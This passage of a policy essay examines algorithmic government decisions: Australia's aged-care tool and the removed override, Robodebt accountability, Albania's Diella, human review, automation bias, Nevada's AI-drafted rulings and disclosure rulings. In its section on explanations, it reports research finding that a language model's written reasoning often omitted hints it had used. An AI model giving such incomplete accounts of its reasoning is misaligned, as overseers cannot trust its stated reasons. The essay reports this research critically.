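A separate algorithm puts people into priority categories, which affect how long they wait for the money.

The government rightly points out that Support at Home is less crude than Robodebt. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* notes that a rules-based algorithm sets the funding, but an assessor still meets the person, so the decision begins with individual evidence. HelloCare (2025) reported that the department has insisted the tool is a rule-based process and not artificial intelligence. That description only partly explains how the tool works. In an internal email of October 2025, an official wrote that the legal rules set out the first two layers but not the third, which consists of regression equations. These are formulas fitted to data that estimate how much each factor adds to a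 result.

Some of the data came from experts, who scored how much support a person would need based on the answers to an assessment, as Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* explains. If the equations were fitted to those scores, as seems likely, the tool estimates how an expert would score a similar person, so it seems odd to stop an expert who has met the person from giving a different answer.

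Open Forum adds that each of the 11 tests has an error rate and that the errors compound. If each test were right 95 percent of the time and the errors were independent, all 11 would be right in only 57 percent of cases, compared with 86 percent for three tests. This calculation exaggerates the practical risk, because assessors rarely need all 11 tests and many errors would not change anyone's level. Open Forum argues more persuasively that nobody has studied how well such integrated assessments predict which services people go on to use and how they fare.

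### The removal of the override

HelloCare reports that guidance from May 2025 let assessors accept or adjust the tool's result, and the software had a button for doing so. On 31 October, the day before the new Aged Care Act took effect, the department told assessment organisations that assessors could now override the result only to recommend certain short-term programmes or residential care. They could not move someone from level 3 to level 4 of ongoing home support.

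Officials had prepared answers to the questions they expected. One question began with the claim that the department was "removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". Their answer was that assessors still used their judgement when completing the tool. In another answer, officials confirmed that there would be no override for First Nations people, although assessors could choose culturally appropriate tests.

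The department's legal argument is strong. Delegates decide the funding level under section 78 of the Act, but they must follow criteria in the Aged Care Rules, and section 81-10 of those rules does not allow them to choose a different level. A delegate who ignored the criteria would be acting unlawfully. But the government can't treat restrictive rules it wrote itself as a constraint imposed by someone else. Although the delegate signs the decision, the rules determine it, so the responsibility belongs with the minister who makes the rules and the officials who advised him.

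In December 2024 the department awarded A$1.5 billion in five-year contracts to the organisations that carry out assessments, according to *Aged care single assessment system*, a page from the national auditor, ANAO. The department planned to monitor use of the override button and raise improper use with those organisations as part of managing their contracts, though it promised to be supportive and educational. Even so, an assessor who thought a result was wrong now had a commercial reason, as well as a legal one, not to say so.

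Some of the strongest objections came from people who had helped build or advise on the system. HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) reports that the tool's designers had described some of its outcomes as wrong. Open Forum writes that the government went against expert advice on human oversight. Aged Care Guide reports that Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's aged-care advisory panel, compared the system to Robodebt because clinicians can't override the algorithm when they disagree with it. The site also reports that officials admitted at a Senate hearing that they had not consulted providers or consumer advocates before removing the override.

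In February 2026, Monique Ryan, an independent MP and doctor, asked the aged-care minister, Sam Rae, whether the reforms were "robo aged care" (Egan, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*, 2026).

### Consistency and limited funds

The department defends the tool by saying it gives people with similar needs the same funding. Without it, two assessors might assign the same person different levels, and a family that argues well might get more than one that does not. The department also says that money for aged care is limited. Moving one person from level 3 to level 4 costs nearly A$8,000 a year, so 10,000 such overrides would cost nearly A$80 million a year.

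Both reasons are reasonable, but neither requires a complete ban. A formula gives the same result for the same answers, but two assessors can still record different answers about the same person. An assessor who believes the result is wrong but cannot lawfully change it may be tempted to go back and describe the person as frailer. An override with written reasons would be easier to supervise than altered answers, and a manager could count how often each assessor used it.

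The department could also limit the cost by setting aside a budget for overrides or having a second clinician approve them. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate inquiry* (2026) argues that preventive care is essential to keeping the system affordable, which suggests that a low funding level may save less than it appears to. If the government wants to ration care more tightly than assessors would, a minister should defend that decision in public rather than let it look like a clinical finding.

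The department's own consultants were cautious about the 22,000 trial assessments it often cites. Taylor Fry, an analytics firm, reviewed the data from the three-month trial in 2023 but did not review the model. It also treated the question of whether the system would work well enough to remove the human decision-maker as outside its scope. The firm considered it prudent to run such a system for a while without letting it set anyone's funding. Assessors had used the incontinence and depression scales on fewer than 3 percent of people, at most about 660 cases for each scale, and had rarely tested cognition in the first half of the trial. That may be enough to show that the questions work, but it is weak evidence for a rule that no assessor may ever correct the result for somebody with dementia.

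### The Ombudsman's report

In April 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman began investigating complaints about the tool. The Australian Human Rights Commission supported the investigation and called for human oversight, transparency and review in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026). HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reports that critics thought the scope too narrow because the Ombudsman was examining complaints about the system, not the algorithm itself.

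The Ombudsman published his report on 26 October. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), he found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and that existing law gave assessors no authority to replace the system's results. He also found that the department had not complied with two of the Robodebt royal commission's recommendations. The commission had recommended plain-language explanations, a route to review, and publication of business rules and algorithms in one, and a body to monitor and audit automated decisions in the other.

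He called the tool a "technological black box" unless the department disclosed more about it. A year earlier, the official who described the regression equations had written that it was not a black-box model and that independent experts could examine it. Both were right in a sense, because the formula was readable but the public had no access to it. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, shortly before the report came out, and the Ombudsman said it was not yet clear whether outsiders could use this information to reproduce a result.

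The Ombudsman did not test whether the tool's clinical results were correct or establish how often people got a wrong one. His finding concerns how the department ran the system, so it supports an override but does not show how many people need one. He did weaken the department's evidence for accuracy. The department had cited the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which it used to adjust the algorithm, but he replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

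Other figures don't fill the gap. Aged Care Guide reports that reviewers affirmed 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, or 59 percent of those they ruled on. People withdrew another 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing. But people with a bad result are the most likely to ask for a review, so the rate among everyone else could be far lower. A campaign petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, cites the deaths of more than 4,800 people waiting for care in 2024–25. Those deaths came before the tool began setting funding in November 2025, so they are evidence of a shortage rather than a fault in the algorithm.

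The Ombudsman recommended a law allowing delegates to substitute their own decision when the result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department "noted" the recommendation without committing to act on it, and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases.

### The Senate and the new review route

Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokesperson, had already introduced a bill with much the same aim, the Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill 2026. According to the petition, the Senate has passed the bill and the government is blocking it in the House of Representatives. The petition is a partisan source because it supports the override, but the government does control the House.

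A Senate committee had been examining the whole programme since 4 November 2025, three days after the programme started, and was due to report on 24 November 2026, according to Parliament of Australia's *Support at Home Program* (2025). The committee's interim report called for immediate changes to the law so that assessors can override the algorithm. Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) says the committee found that flawed scoring caused severe delays in care, raised costs and pushed vulnerable people into hospital. The committee also wanted older people's payments towards their services reviewed, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). The committee's finding about harm goes further than the findings of the Ombudsman, who had not measured wrong outcomes.

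The government has made limited concessions. In June it changed how assessors can correct errors, and in early July it made a further concession that was called a "damning admission", according to SBS News' *'Damning admission'* (2026). It now expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, and has promised an independent review of the classification and priority mechanisms, due in the first half of that year.

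The new review route could correct some bad results, but only after the older person has received the wrong level and somebody has noticed, objected and waited. An assessor with an override can correct the level before the decision goes out. The delegate who signed the original decision still can't meaningfully answer for it.

### What happened to the Robodebt officials

Australia has also tried to assign responsibility after the event. The Robodebt royal commission reported in July 2023 and put its referrals of individuals in a sealed chapter. It found that Scott Morrison, who took the proposal to cabinet as social services minister in 2015 and later became prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected the finding and left parliament in 2024.

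The Australian Public Service Commission investigated 16 current and former officials. In September 2024 it announced that 12 of them had breached the public service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. It named only Kathryn Campbell (12 breaches) and Renée Leon (13 breaches), both former heads of the department that ran the scheme. Sanctions for people still in the service included reprimands, fines and demotions, but the commission could not punish those who had left.

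Leon replied that she had ordered a halt to the scheme when ministers delayed, and had lost her job soon afterwards. Her case shows how hard it is to establish years later who was responsible. A written request to stop, with a minister's written answer, would have settled much of the argument at the time.

The royal commission had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which decided in June 2024 not to investigate. Its inspector then found that the head of the commission had not properly removed himself from that decision despite a conflict of interest. After an independent reviewer reconsidered the matter, the commission announced in February 2025 that it would investigate all six. This was more than five years after the scheme ended and ten years after department lawyers first warned that averaging might be unlawful.

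### Albania's AI minister

Albania appeared to take the opposite approach in September 2025, when its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a piece of software called Diella as a member of his cabinet. Diella had begun as an assistant on the government's website and appears on screen as a woman in traditional dress. It was to take over decisions on public tenders in stages, which Rama promised would make procurement free of corruption. The idea has an obvious appeal in a country with a long record of rigged contracts, because software has no relatives to favor and cannot take bribes.

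The people who configure Diella still write the criteria for a tender, decide which documents count and can change the system's instructions. In December 2025, the two most senior officials of the state agency that developed Diella were placed under house arrest in an investigation into alleged tender-rigging. The allegations concerned the agency's own contracts, not Diella's decisions, but they show why officials remain part of the process even when they no longer make the final choice.

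Software can't be a minister under Albania's constitution, which reserves the office for people who could sit in parliament. The president's decree therefore made Prime Minister Edi Rama responsible for creating and running Diella, the virtual minister. A company that loses a tender because of Diella's assessment can hold Rama to account, provided that he can find out why it lost and has the power to correct the result.

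## Making human review effective

An official can have the power to correct an automated result and never use it. An agency's promise that a person reviews every case may mean that an officer reads the payslips and calls the employer, or that an officer clicks "confirm" on 200 cases in a morning. The law rarely specifies which kind of review is required. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) observed that European law had embraced a right to a human decision and American law was moving the same way, but that no jurisdiction had defined the right precisely.

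### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs the legal power to depart from the software's result. Australia's aged-care assessors no longer have that power for ongoing home care. The power should include leaving a case open. An officer who has just asked an employer for a roster does not yet have grounds to uphold or cancel the café worker's debt, and would have to guess if the screen offered only those two options.

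The officer also needs more information than the software had. Nobody can check a fraud score of 0.9 from the score alone. In the café worker's case, the roster exposed the mistake because it showed when the shifts took place. Getting a roster takes time, so the agency should work out how long a proper check takes before it decides how many officers to employ.

Reviewers' training has to cover the law as well as the software. *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang et al., 2026) retells the story of a researcher who asked a California unemployment claims processor why he kept passing questions to senior colleagues. He replied, "I've only been here 17 years." A short course can't replace that kind of experience, but it can teach the software's known faults, such as confusing the date of payment with the date of work.

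Reviewers must not be worse off for disagreeing with the software. Few agencies would openly punish an officer for it, but extra work can also be a deterrent. If upholding a flag takes one click and cancelling it takes a written explanation and a supervisor's signature, a tired officer is likely to uphold it. Asking for only a sentence of reasons in either case would make the work equal. Fear of blame also discourages disagreement, because officers can point to the software only if their mistake was to follow it. Officials may follow a computer's advice to reduce their own responsibility, according to *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025).

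### Green's case against relying on oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies, including laws and guidance documents. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" oversight without defining it. Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies require. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves.

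Green thinks policies requiring human review also do harm, because they make flawed tools look safe. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but when the public raised concerns, it described the algorithm as only a "second opinion" that staff would review. Green finds a similar contradiction in the *Loomis* ruling on sentencing. A risk score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so if it may not change any, a judge has no reason to look at it.

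Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they adopt it, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to get public approval. If officials wouldn't trust a tool without frequent overrides, they should improve it or stop using it.

Green's doubts about people's ability to oversee software are most convincing when the person and the software have the same information. A judge who overrides a risk score replaces its prediction with their own, but an officer with the café worker's roster can see that $250 belongs in the previous fortnight without predicting anything. Much of Green's evidence comes from bail, policing and laboratory prediction tasks, so it is a stronger argument against relying on officers who reread a score than on officers who gather evidence. His point about false reassurance applies to both, because an agency can promise to gather evidence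 and then hire only enough people to reread scores.

### Individual justice

Even if reviewers didn't reduce errors on average, people might still be entitled to have a person consider their case. In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve individual justice, which means assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it with previous cases or generalising from them.

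Suppose the café worker asks the agency to waive the $50 debt because they spent the money on a bus fare to a parent's funeral. A model trained on past waivers can estimate how officers decided similar requests, but an officer can consider whether recovering the money would be unfair to this worker, even if nobody has made such a request before.

Schauer's argument about generalisations is a problem for this view, since an officer's sense of what is unfair also comes from other cases. Language models are another problem because they can read the worker's letter and respond to a fact that no designer foresaw, which older scoring systems could not do. Both points weaken the claim that only a person could reach the right answer, but they matter less if the worker is owed consideration by someone who has authority over the case and can answer for the result. Either way, the argument concerns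 decisions like the waiver, not the 50-cent reduction.

### What experiments have found

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output when other information shows it is wrong. Research on it began with aviation and similar monitoring tasks, where people overlooked problems the system failed to flag and followed advice that other evidence contradicted. Green reports that training reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. He also describes London police who judged live facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

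Child-protection workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a risk score to help decide which calls about possible child maltreatment to investigate, and a technical fault gave some families the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that the workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The workers had the caller's account as well as the score, which probably helped.

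In 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments from the Netherlands in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. Participants made a hypothetical decision about renewing teachers' contracts. They saw a prediction of a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that conflicted with other evidence.

| Participants | Did they follow the algorithm more than the expert? | Did they follow advice more when it matched a stereotype? |
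|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | No | Not tested |
| 904 citizens | No | Yes, from either source |
| 1,345 civil servants | No | No |

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call the tendency in the last column "selective adherence". They suggest that the civil servants avoided it because the study took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which had made officials more alert to discrimination. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the effect of a scandal may fade. The results on automation bias show only that participants trusted an algorithm no more than an expert, and they could have trusted both too much. The participants also did not have a queue of 25 cases to work through.

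In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge saw a risk assessment in a randomly chosen half or so of real cases. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. The assessment's recommendations did not significantly improve the accuracy of decisions on cash bail. Replacing the judge with the risk score, or with a language model, made the decisions less accurate. The trial is good evidence that adding a score to a human decision may achieve little, though newer language models might do better than the one tested.

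According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, automation bias persists with newer AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, and its size seems to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable. There is much less evidence about benefit officers who review a language model's work. Afane and colleagues tested the models without human reviewers, but their results show the errors a reviewer would have to catch.

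Researchers worked with Colorado's labour department to write 250 questions about unemployment benefits. In 56 percent of them, they deliberately left out facts needed for an answer, so the correct response was that the case could not be decided yet. In one example, a worker quits after a permanent pay cut from $35 to $25 an hour. Whether that worker qualifies depends partly on whether the employer cut everyone's pay or only theirs. Four AI systems, given the relevant law and the state's guidance, answered 84 to 90 percent of the complete cases correctly, but recognised a missing fact in only 15 percent of the incomplete ones on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly denied benefits in 68 percent of the incomplete cases.

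When told to hold back if facts were missing, GPT 5.2 recognised 90 percent of the incomplete cases, but its accuracy on complete cases fell from 85 to 68 percent because it refused to decide many of them. Afane and colleagues got 89 percent on both kinds of case by splitting the work into steps. One step listed what the law required, another compared each requirement with the facts, and a third checked the comparison before the system could give an answer. Companies have since released stronger models, which may need less help. A list of missing facts would still be more useful to a reviewer than a confident draft, because it shows where to look. Another experiment would be needed to test whether officers make better decisions with such a list.

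### Eighteen minutes a case

The fraud model for the hypothetical benefit flagged 6,500 recipients, of whom 1,600 had claimed wrongly and 4,900 had not. If 13 officers have 20 working days to review them, each officer must review 25 cases a day, which leaves 18 minutes per case in a seven-and-a-half-hour day. In that time, an officer can read a payroll record and send the employer a question, but can't wait for a reply.

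If the officers uphold 95 percent of the flags, they cancel 325. Even if all 325 were wrong, 4,575 wrong flags would remain. About 74 percent of the people whose flags the officers upheld would have done nothing wrong, and each of their files would include a record of human review.

A manager who noticed this might tell officers to override more often. Perfect reviewers would cancel about 75 percent of these flags, but reviewers can hit that figure without being any good:

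| | Flags cancelled | Wrong flags cancelled | Correct flags cancelled | Wrong flags upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers who uphold 95%, at best | 325 | 325 | 0 | 4,575 |
| Officers who check carefully | 4,875 | 4,700 | 175 | 200 |
| Officers who cancel three in four at random | 4,875 | 3,675 | 1,200 | 1,225 |

The last two rows have the same override rate, but the officers who choose at random uphold six times as many wrong flags. A low override rate can also be appropriate. If 99 percent of a system's results were correct, officers who changed 25 percent of them would mostly be replacing correct results with wrong ones. An override rate is therefore of little use until the agency has measured the error rates of both the software and its officers.

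### Measuring the reviewers

*Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that American agencies have a legal duty to make such measurements. Under the *Mathews* test, courts weigh the risk of a wrongful loss, and an agency can't know whether software or people pose the greater risk unless it tests both. Agencies should not assume that people decide correctly. In 2023, US agencies made nearly half of their food assistance denials improperly or without adequate notice.

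The most direct method is to test officers on cases with known answers. Senior staff settle old cases using employers' records, then add them to the daily queue without telling officers which cases are tests. One extra case a day for each of the 13 officers would cut the time per case to about 17 minutes and produce 260 results in 20 days. If 130 of the test cases were wrong flags and the officers upheld 39 of them, the agency could estimate that officers miss about 30 percent of wrong flags, give or take 8 percentage points. Each officer would have seen only ten wrong flags, too few to rank individuals fairly.

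In a blind first judgment, the officer reads the evidence and records a provisional answer before seeing the software's. Green considers this promising because experiments have found that people can make better use of an algorithm's advice if they commit to an answer first. It also leaves a record of how often officers changed their answers after seeing the software's, and test cases can show whether those changes were improvements. For reviews of fraud flags, the agency would have to mix in some recipients whom the model had not flagged. Otherwise officers would know that the model had flagged every case they were given.

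Double review works on live cases. A second officer decides a random sample without seeing the first officer's answer. If both make mistakes independently and at the same rate, and there are only two possible answers, then:

share of cases on which they disagree = 2 × error rate × (1 − error rate)

If two officers reviewing the same cases disagreed on 18 percent of them, that would imply that each officer is wrong in 10 percent. The real rate could be higher, because two officers who trust the same misleading payroll record will agree and both be wrong. Reviewing 650 of the 6,500 cases twice would take 195 hours, or two extra days for each of the 13 officers.

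### Nevada's AI-drafted rulings

Nevada's employment agency plans to have a Google language model draft rulings for human referees in unemployment appeals. Currently, a referee holds a hearing, takes evidence from both sides and issues a written decision within 30 days. The model will review the hearing transcript and documents, look up state law and draft the ruling. Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* reports that the referee will then sign or revise the draft, and that the agency will investigate each disagreement.

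The contract requires at least 90 percent of the drafts to be correct, as judged by state workers, and the agency has tested the system on old appeals. A committee was to look for bias and invented facts every week during development and every quarter after launch. Even at 90 percent accuracy, 10,000 appeals would produce 1,000 wrong drafts, and referees who caught 70 percent of them would still sign 300 wrong rulings. The 90 percent figure may overstate accuracy if the workers read the drafts before forming their own view.

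Officials have given conflicting accounts of whether Nevada's AI system for unemployment appeals is in use. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) quotes Carl Stanfield, chief information officer of the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation, describing the system as though referees already relied on it, with drafting taking two minutes and checking three to five. The department's award entry, *Transforming Public Service* (2025), claims that decisions are up to 75 percent faster but gives no error rate or override rate.

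In March 2026, however, The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported that the agency was still testing the tool and would start using it "in the coming weeks". Disappointing accuracy had delayed the launch. Christopher Sewell, the agency's director, said the tool had sometimes cited the wrong law or missed documents, and that both faults had been fixed. The speed figures from 2025 may therefore describe trials rather than routine decisions. An undated opinion column, The Nevada Independent's *Wrong answers, faster*, says the tool has since rolled out, but an opinion column is weak evidence of that.

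Critics doubt that the review can be both quick and thorough. Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services told Gizmodo that the time savings "only happens if the review is very cursory". By March 2026 the agency expected a review to take 10 to 30 minutes. That could save hours on a complicated appeal, but some simple ones take only 10 minutes without the tool. According to the opinion column, a referee who keeps rejecting drafts will also become known as the bottleneck. The agency's plan to investigate disagreements could add to this pressure if it assumes the referee is at fault, but could reduce it if the agency examines the software.

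Mistakes may also be hard to undo. Elizabeth Carmona, a senior attorney at Nevada Legal Services, pointed out that a court cannot substitute its own view of the facts for the referee's, so a fact that the model invented could survive an appeal. State senator Dina Neal objected that AI can be used in claimants' cases without their consent.

The one real advantage of Nevada's design is that the referee heard the witnesses. The agency could use this better by asking referees to write down the result and the main facts as soon as the hearing ends, before the model produces anything. This would take a few minutes and show the agency how often a draft changes a referee's mind.

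### When a second decision is worth its cost

Overrides can make decisions less consistent and more biased. Green cites studies in which American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. An agency that removed overrides would avoid this, but it would also leave all of the software's mistakes uncorrected, including any bias.

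A better response is to monitor how officers use their power to override the software. The agency can send different officers test files that are identical except for the name and compare their decisions. It can also require a second signature when an officer wants to treat someone more harshly than the software recommended. This requirement would limit the damage from prejudice, though officers could still be more lenient with some groups than with others.

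Review also costs money and adds some errors of its own. Leaving aside harms that are hard to price, it is worthwhile when:

value of errors corrected > value of errors added + cost of the reviewers' time

Suppose an officer's time costs $50 an hour, so an 18-minute review costs $15, and each upheld flag leads to a $125 debt. Reviewing all 6,500 flags costs $97,500. If officers cancel 60 percent of the wrong flags, they prevent $367,500 in false debts, and if they mistakenly cancel 10 percent of the correct ones, the agency loses $20,000. The review is worth its cost, even before counting the distress of a false accusation.

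Checking every routine payment would cost far more than the errors it might catch. Reviewing the benefit's 2.6 million annual payments at $15 each would cost $39 million. If the formula got one payment in a thousand wrong by $100, the errors would total $260,000 a year. The agency would do better to check a random sample, fix the faults it finds and have officers spend the time saved on debts, refusals and waivers.

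## Telling people what was decided and why

The officer who reviewed the café worker's file knows why the debt is $50. The worker knows only what the agency puts in its letter, and must decide from it whether to pay, ask for a waiver or appeal. To make that choice, the worker needs to know:

1. that the agency used software, and for what;
2. the facts it relied on, and where each came from;
3. the rule it applied, with the arithmetic;
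4. the official who answers for the decision;
5. what would change the result;
6. how to challenge it, and by when.

A bad notice of the debt might read:

> Our system has identified an overpayment of $50. This may be due to changes in your income, employment or household. You must repay this amount by 30 April. If you disagree, please contact us.

A good notice of the same debt is longer:

> You owe us $50 for the fortnight from 15 to 28 February. You reported no earnings for that fortnight, but your employer's payroll record shows it paid you $400 on 14 March. You told us $250 of this was for shifts in the February fortnight, and your employer's roster confirms it. Under section 12 of the Income Benefit Act, your payment goes down by 50 cents for each dollar you earn above $150 in a fortnight. You earned $250, so we should have paid you $500, but we paid you $550. A computer program found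 the difference between your report and the payroll record. Ana Ruiz, a benefits officer, then checked the dates and decided that you owe the money. Her number is 555 0142. The debt may be smaller if you worked some of these shifts before 15 February, or if part of the $250 repaid you for expenses. We must cancel it if making you pay would be unfair, so please tell us about any reason it would be. You can challenge this decision by calling or writing to us by 30 April, and you do not have to pay while we look at it again. We will send you the payroll record and the roster if you ask.

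Nothing in the bad notice is false, but the worker can't tell which payslip to look for. The good one takes little extra work, because the officer has already recorded most of its contents in the file. The good notice mentions shifts before 15 February because the worker may have an unused $150 allowance in that earlier fortnight, which few recipients would think of. If the fraud model had picked out the file for checking, the agency should mention that too.

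### Explanations and legal reasons

People use "explanation" to mean several things. An explanation of the system describes how it treats everyone, for example that a model uses past investigations to estimate the chance of under-reporting. An explanation of the case identifies what produced one person's result, for example that a score of 0.9 was high mainly because the person had two jobs and three addresses. Legal reasons justify the result by applying a rule to the facts the agency found.

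A list of influential variables can accurately explain a case without justifying the decision. The benefit statute reduces payments because of earnings and does not mention addresses. If the agency raised a debt because of the score, the worker could prove that one address was a clerical error but would still not have shown what they earned.

Such lists can also mislead people about what would change the result. Suppose a model starts at 0.6 and adds 0.3 only when somebody has both a second job and three addresses. A common method, based on Shapley values from game theory, splits the increase equally and assigns 0.15 to each factor. A recipient with a score of 0.9 might conclude that correcting the address record would leave 0.75, still above an investigation threshold of 0.7. In fact the score would fall to 0.6, below the threshold.

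Language models raise a different problem, because they write reasons that look like an official's. Caputo warns that a model may cite factors that did not determine a refusal, or evidence that is not in the record. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) supports this concern with experiments that added hints about the answer to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to reach its answer, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25 percent of the time. Newer models may do better, but an agency can't tell from the written reasons alone whether they are the ones that determined the decision.

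Human officials also rationalise. If an officer weighs the evidence and adopts a model's draft because it matches their own view, the reasons are the officer's, however the model produced the draft. If the officer only signs the draft, it may be that nobody decided for those reasons. Caputo recommends checking each citation against the record and testing the stated reasons on similar cases. For example, if a model recommends refusing a waiver because the café worker has savings, the agency can remove the savings from a copy of the file and run it again several times. If the model still recommends refusal, the savings probably did not drive the result. For the 50-cent reduction, the agency can avoid the problem by having the payment program record each step and using the language model only to put that record into plain words.

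### Idaho's secret budgets

Idaho's Medicaid programme sets a yearly care budget for each adult with a developmental disability living outside an institution. In 2011 it cut some of these budgets. When the people affected asked how it had calculated the amounts, officials replied that this was a trade secret, according to the ACLU, the civil liberties group whose Idaho branch brought the case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*. A federal judge soon ordered the state to disclose the formula.

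*Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), by Judge B. Lynn Winmill of the US District Court for the District of Idaho, describes a simple method in which an assessor filled in a form and software converted the answers into a dollar amount. One woman's calculation started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, before further adjustments.

The data behind those amounts were poor. The state had started with 3,512 records, one of which gave a budget of $24 million, and could use only 733 of them to build the formula. Its own staff estimated that the budgets would be too low for 10 to 15 percent of participants. Earlier, when staff still reconsidered budgets by hand, they raised 62 percent of those they reconsidered, though people with adequate budgets probably had little reason to ask for a review. Nobody could have found these faults from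 a budget letter, so disclosing the formula mattered even to people who would never read it.

The state drafted three notices, and Winmill rejected all of them. The first did not give the reasons for a reduction. According to The Spokesman-Review's *On Medicaid cuts* (2014), he objected that the second explained only that several factors might have affected a budget, not which ones had affected the recipient's. The third let an assessor tick a box to show that she had "observed or verified" a change, such as better language skills. An assessor who had relied on somebody else's remark could tick the box without explanation, and the recipient would not know what to dispute. Winmill suggested separate boxes and a space to explain how the assessor had verified the change.

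The state also kept a scoring booklet out of appeal hearings. Assessors used it to score tasks such as copying a circle, then transferred and added the points by hand. A difference of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The publisher feared that copies of the booklet would reduce its sales and let people prepare for the test. Winmill applied the *Mathews* factors and found that the risk of error outweighed this harm, which a court could reduce by limiting who saw the relevant pages. He told the state to plan for recipients to use those pages in their appeals.

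Even a perfectly written notice would not have helped many recipients. A service coordinator testified that most of her clients could not read the notice, and almost 39 percent of participants had no guardian or conservator. Winmill therefore ordered the state to plan how it would find a competent person to help each recipient before it confirmed a cut.

Progress since then has been slow. In 2023 the court refused to let the state keep another assessment tool's procedures secret, according to ACLU of Idaho (2023). According to the group's page on the case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up work on a replacement system, but the state had still not introduced a fair one by November 2025.

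### Houston's teacher scores

Idaho could disclose its formula because the state had built it. Houston's school district had bought its method from a software company, SAS, and did not know the details. From 2011 to 2015 the district rated teachers partly by how much their pupils' test results improved compared with the state average. SAS divided each teacher's score by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and sorted the results into five bands. A teacher at −2.01 fell into the lowest band and one at −1.99 did not, although the difference meant nothing. The district aimed to retain no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

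Nine teachers and their union sued. In the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, 2017), Judge Stephen Smith found that teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores. The district never audited the scores, and the union's expert could not reproduce them despite seeing far more of the code than any teacher could. The district would not promptly correct an error it found, because recalculating would cost money and might change every other teacher's score.

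Smith relied on a 1982 case about air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. The urine samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested, and a description of the laboratory's methods was no substitute. Similarly, the district's leaflets explained the scoring system to teachers but did not let them check a score. Smith reasoned that if an agency can't give people due process while using a secret algorithm, the remedy is to overturn the agency's policy and let the algorithm stay secret, so he did not order SAS to reveal its secrets.

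The ruling let the teachers' claim about procedure go to trial but rejected their other claims. They had argued that the scores were biased and unreliable, and Education Week (2017) reported that teachers of high-achieving pupils and of children learning English risked lower scores. Smith held that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools" if they have some rational connection to a legitimate goal. A right to check the calculation therefore doesn't guarantee that it measures anything worthwhile.

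The parties settled in October 2017. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers over such scores as long as the teachers could not independently test or challenge them, according to a union announcement reposted by Ravitch (2017). The district also agreed to pay $237,000 in legal costs, according to AFT, the national teachers' union.

### The right to an explanation in Europe

The EU's Court of Justice faced a similar conflict in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment, and the customer asked the credit agency how it had made the assessment. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions.

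The Court held that the credit agency had to explain, in terms the customer could understand, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. A complex formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the interests in that case. National law can't exclude trade secrets from disclosure as a general rule.

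This is more flexible than the Houston approach, because someone independent sees the secret and can release as much as the person needs. But it applies to automated decisions as defined in Article 22, so it may not help people whom a model only flagged for an officer's attention.

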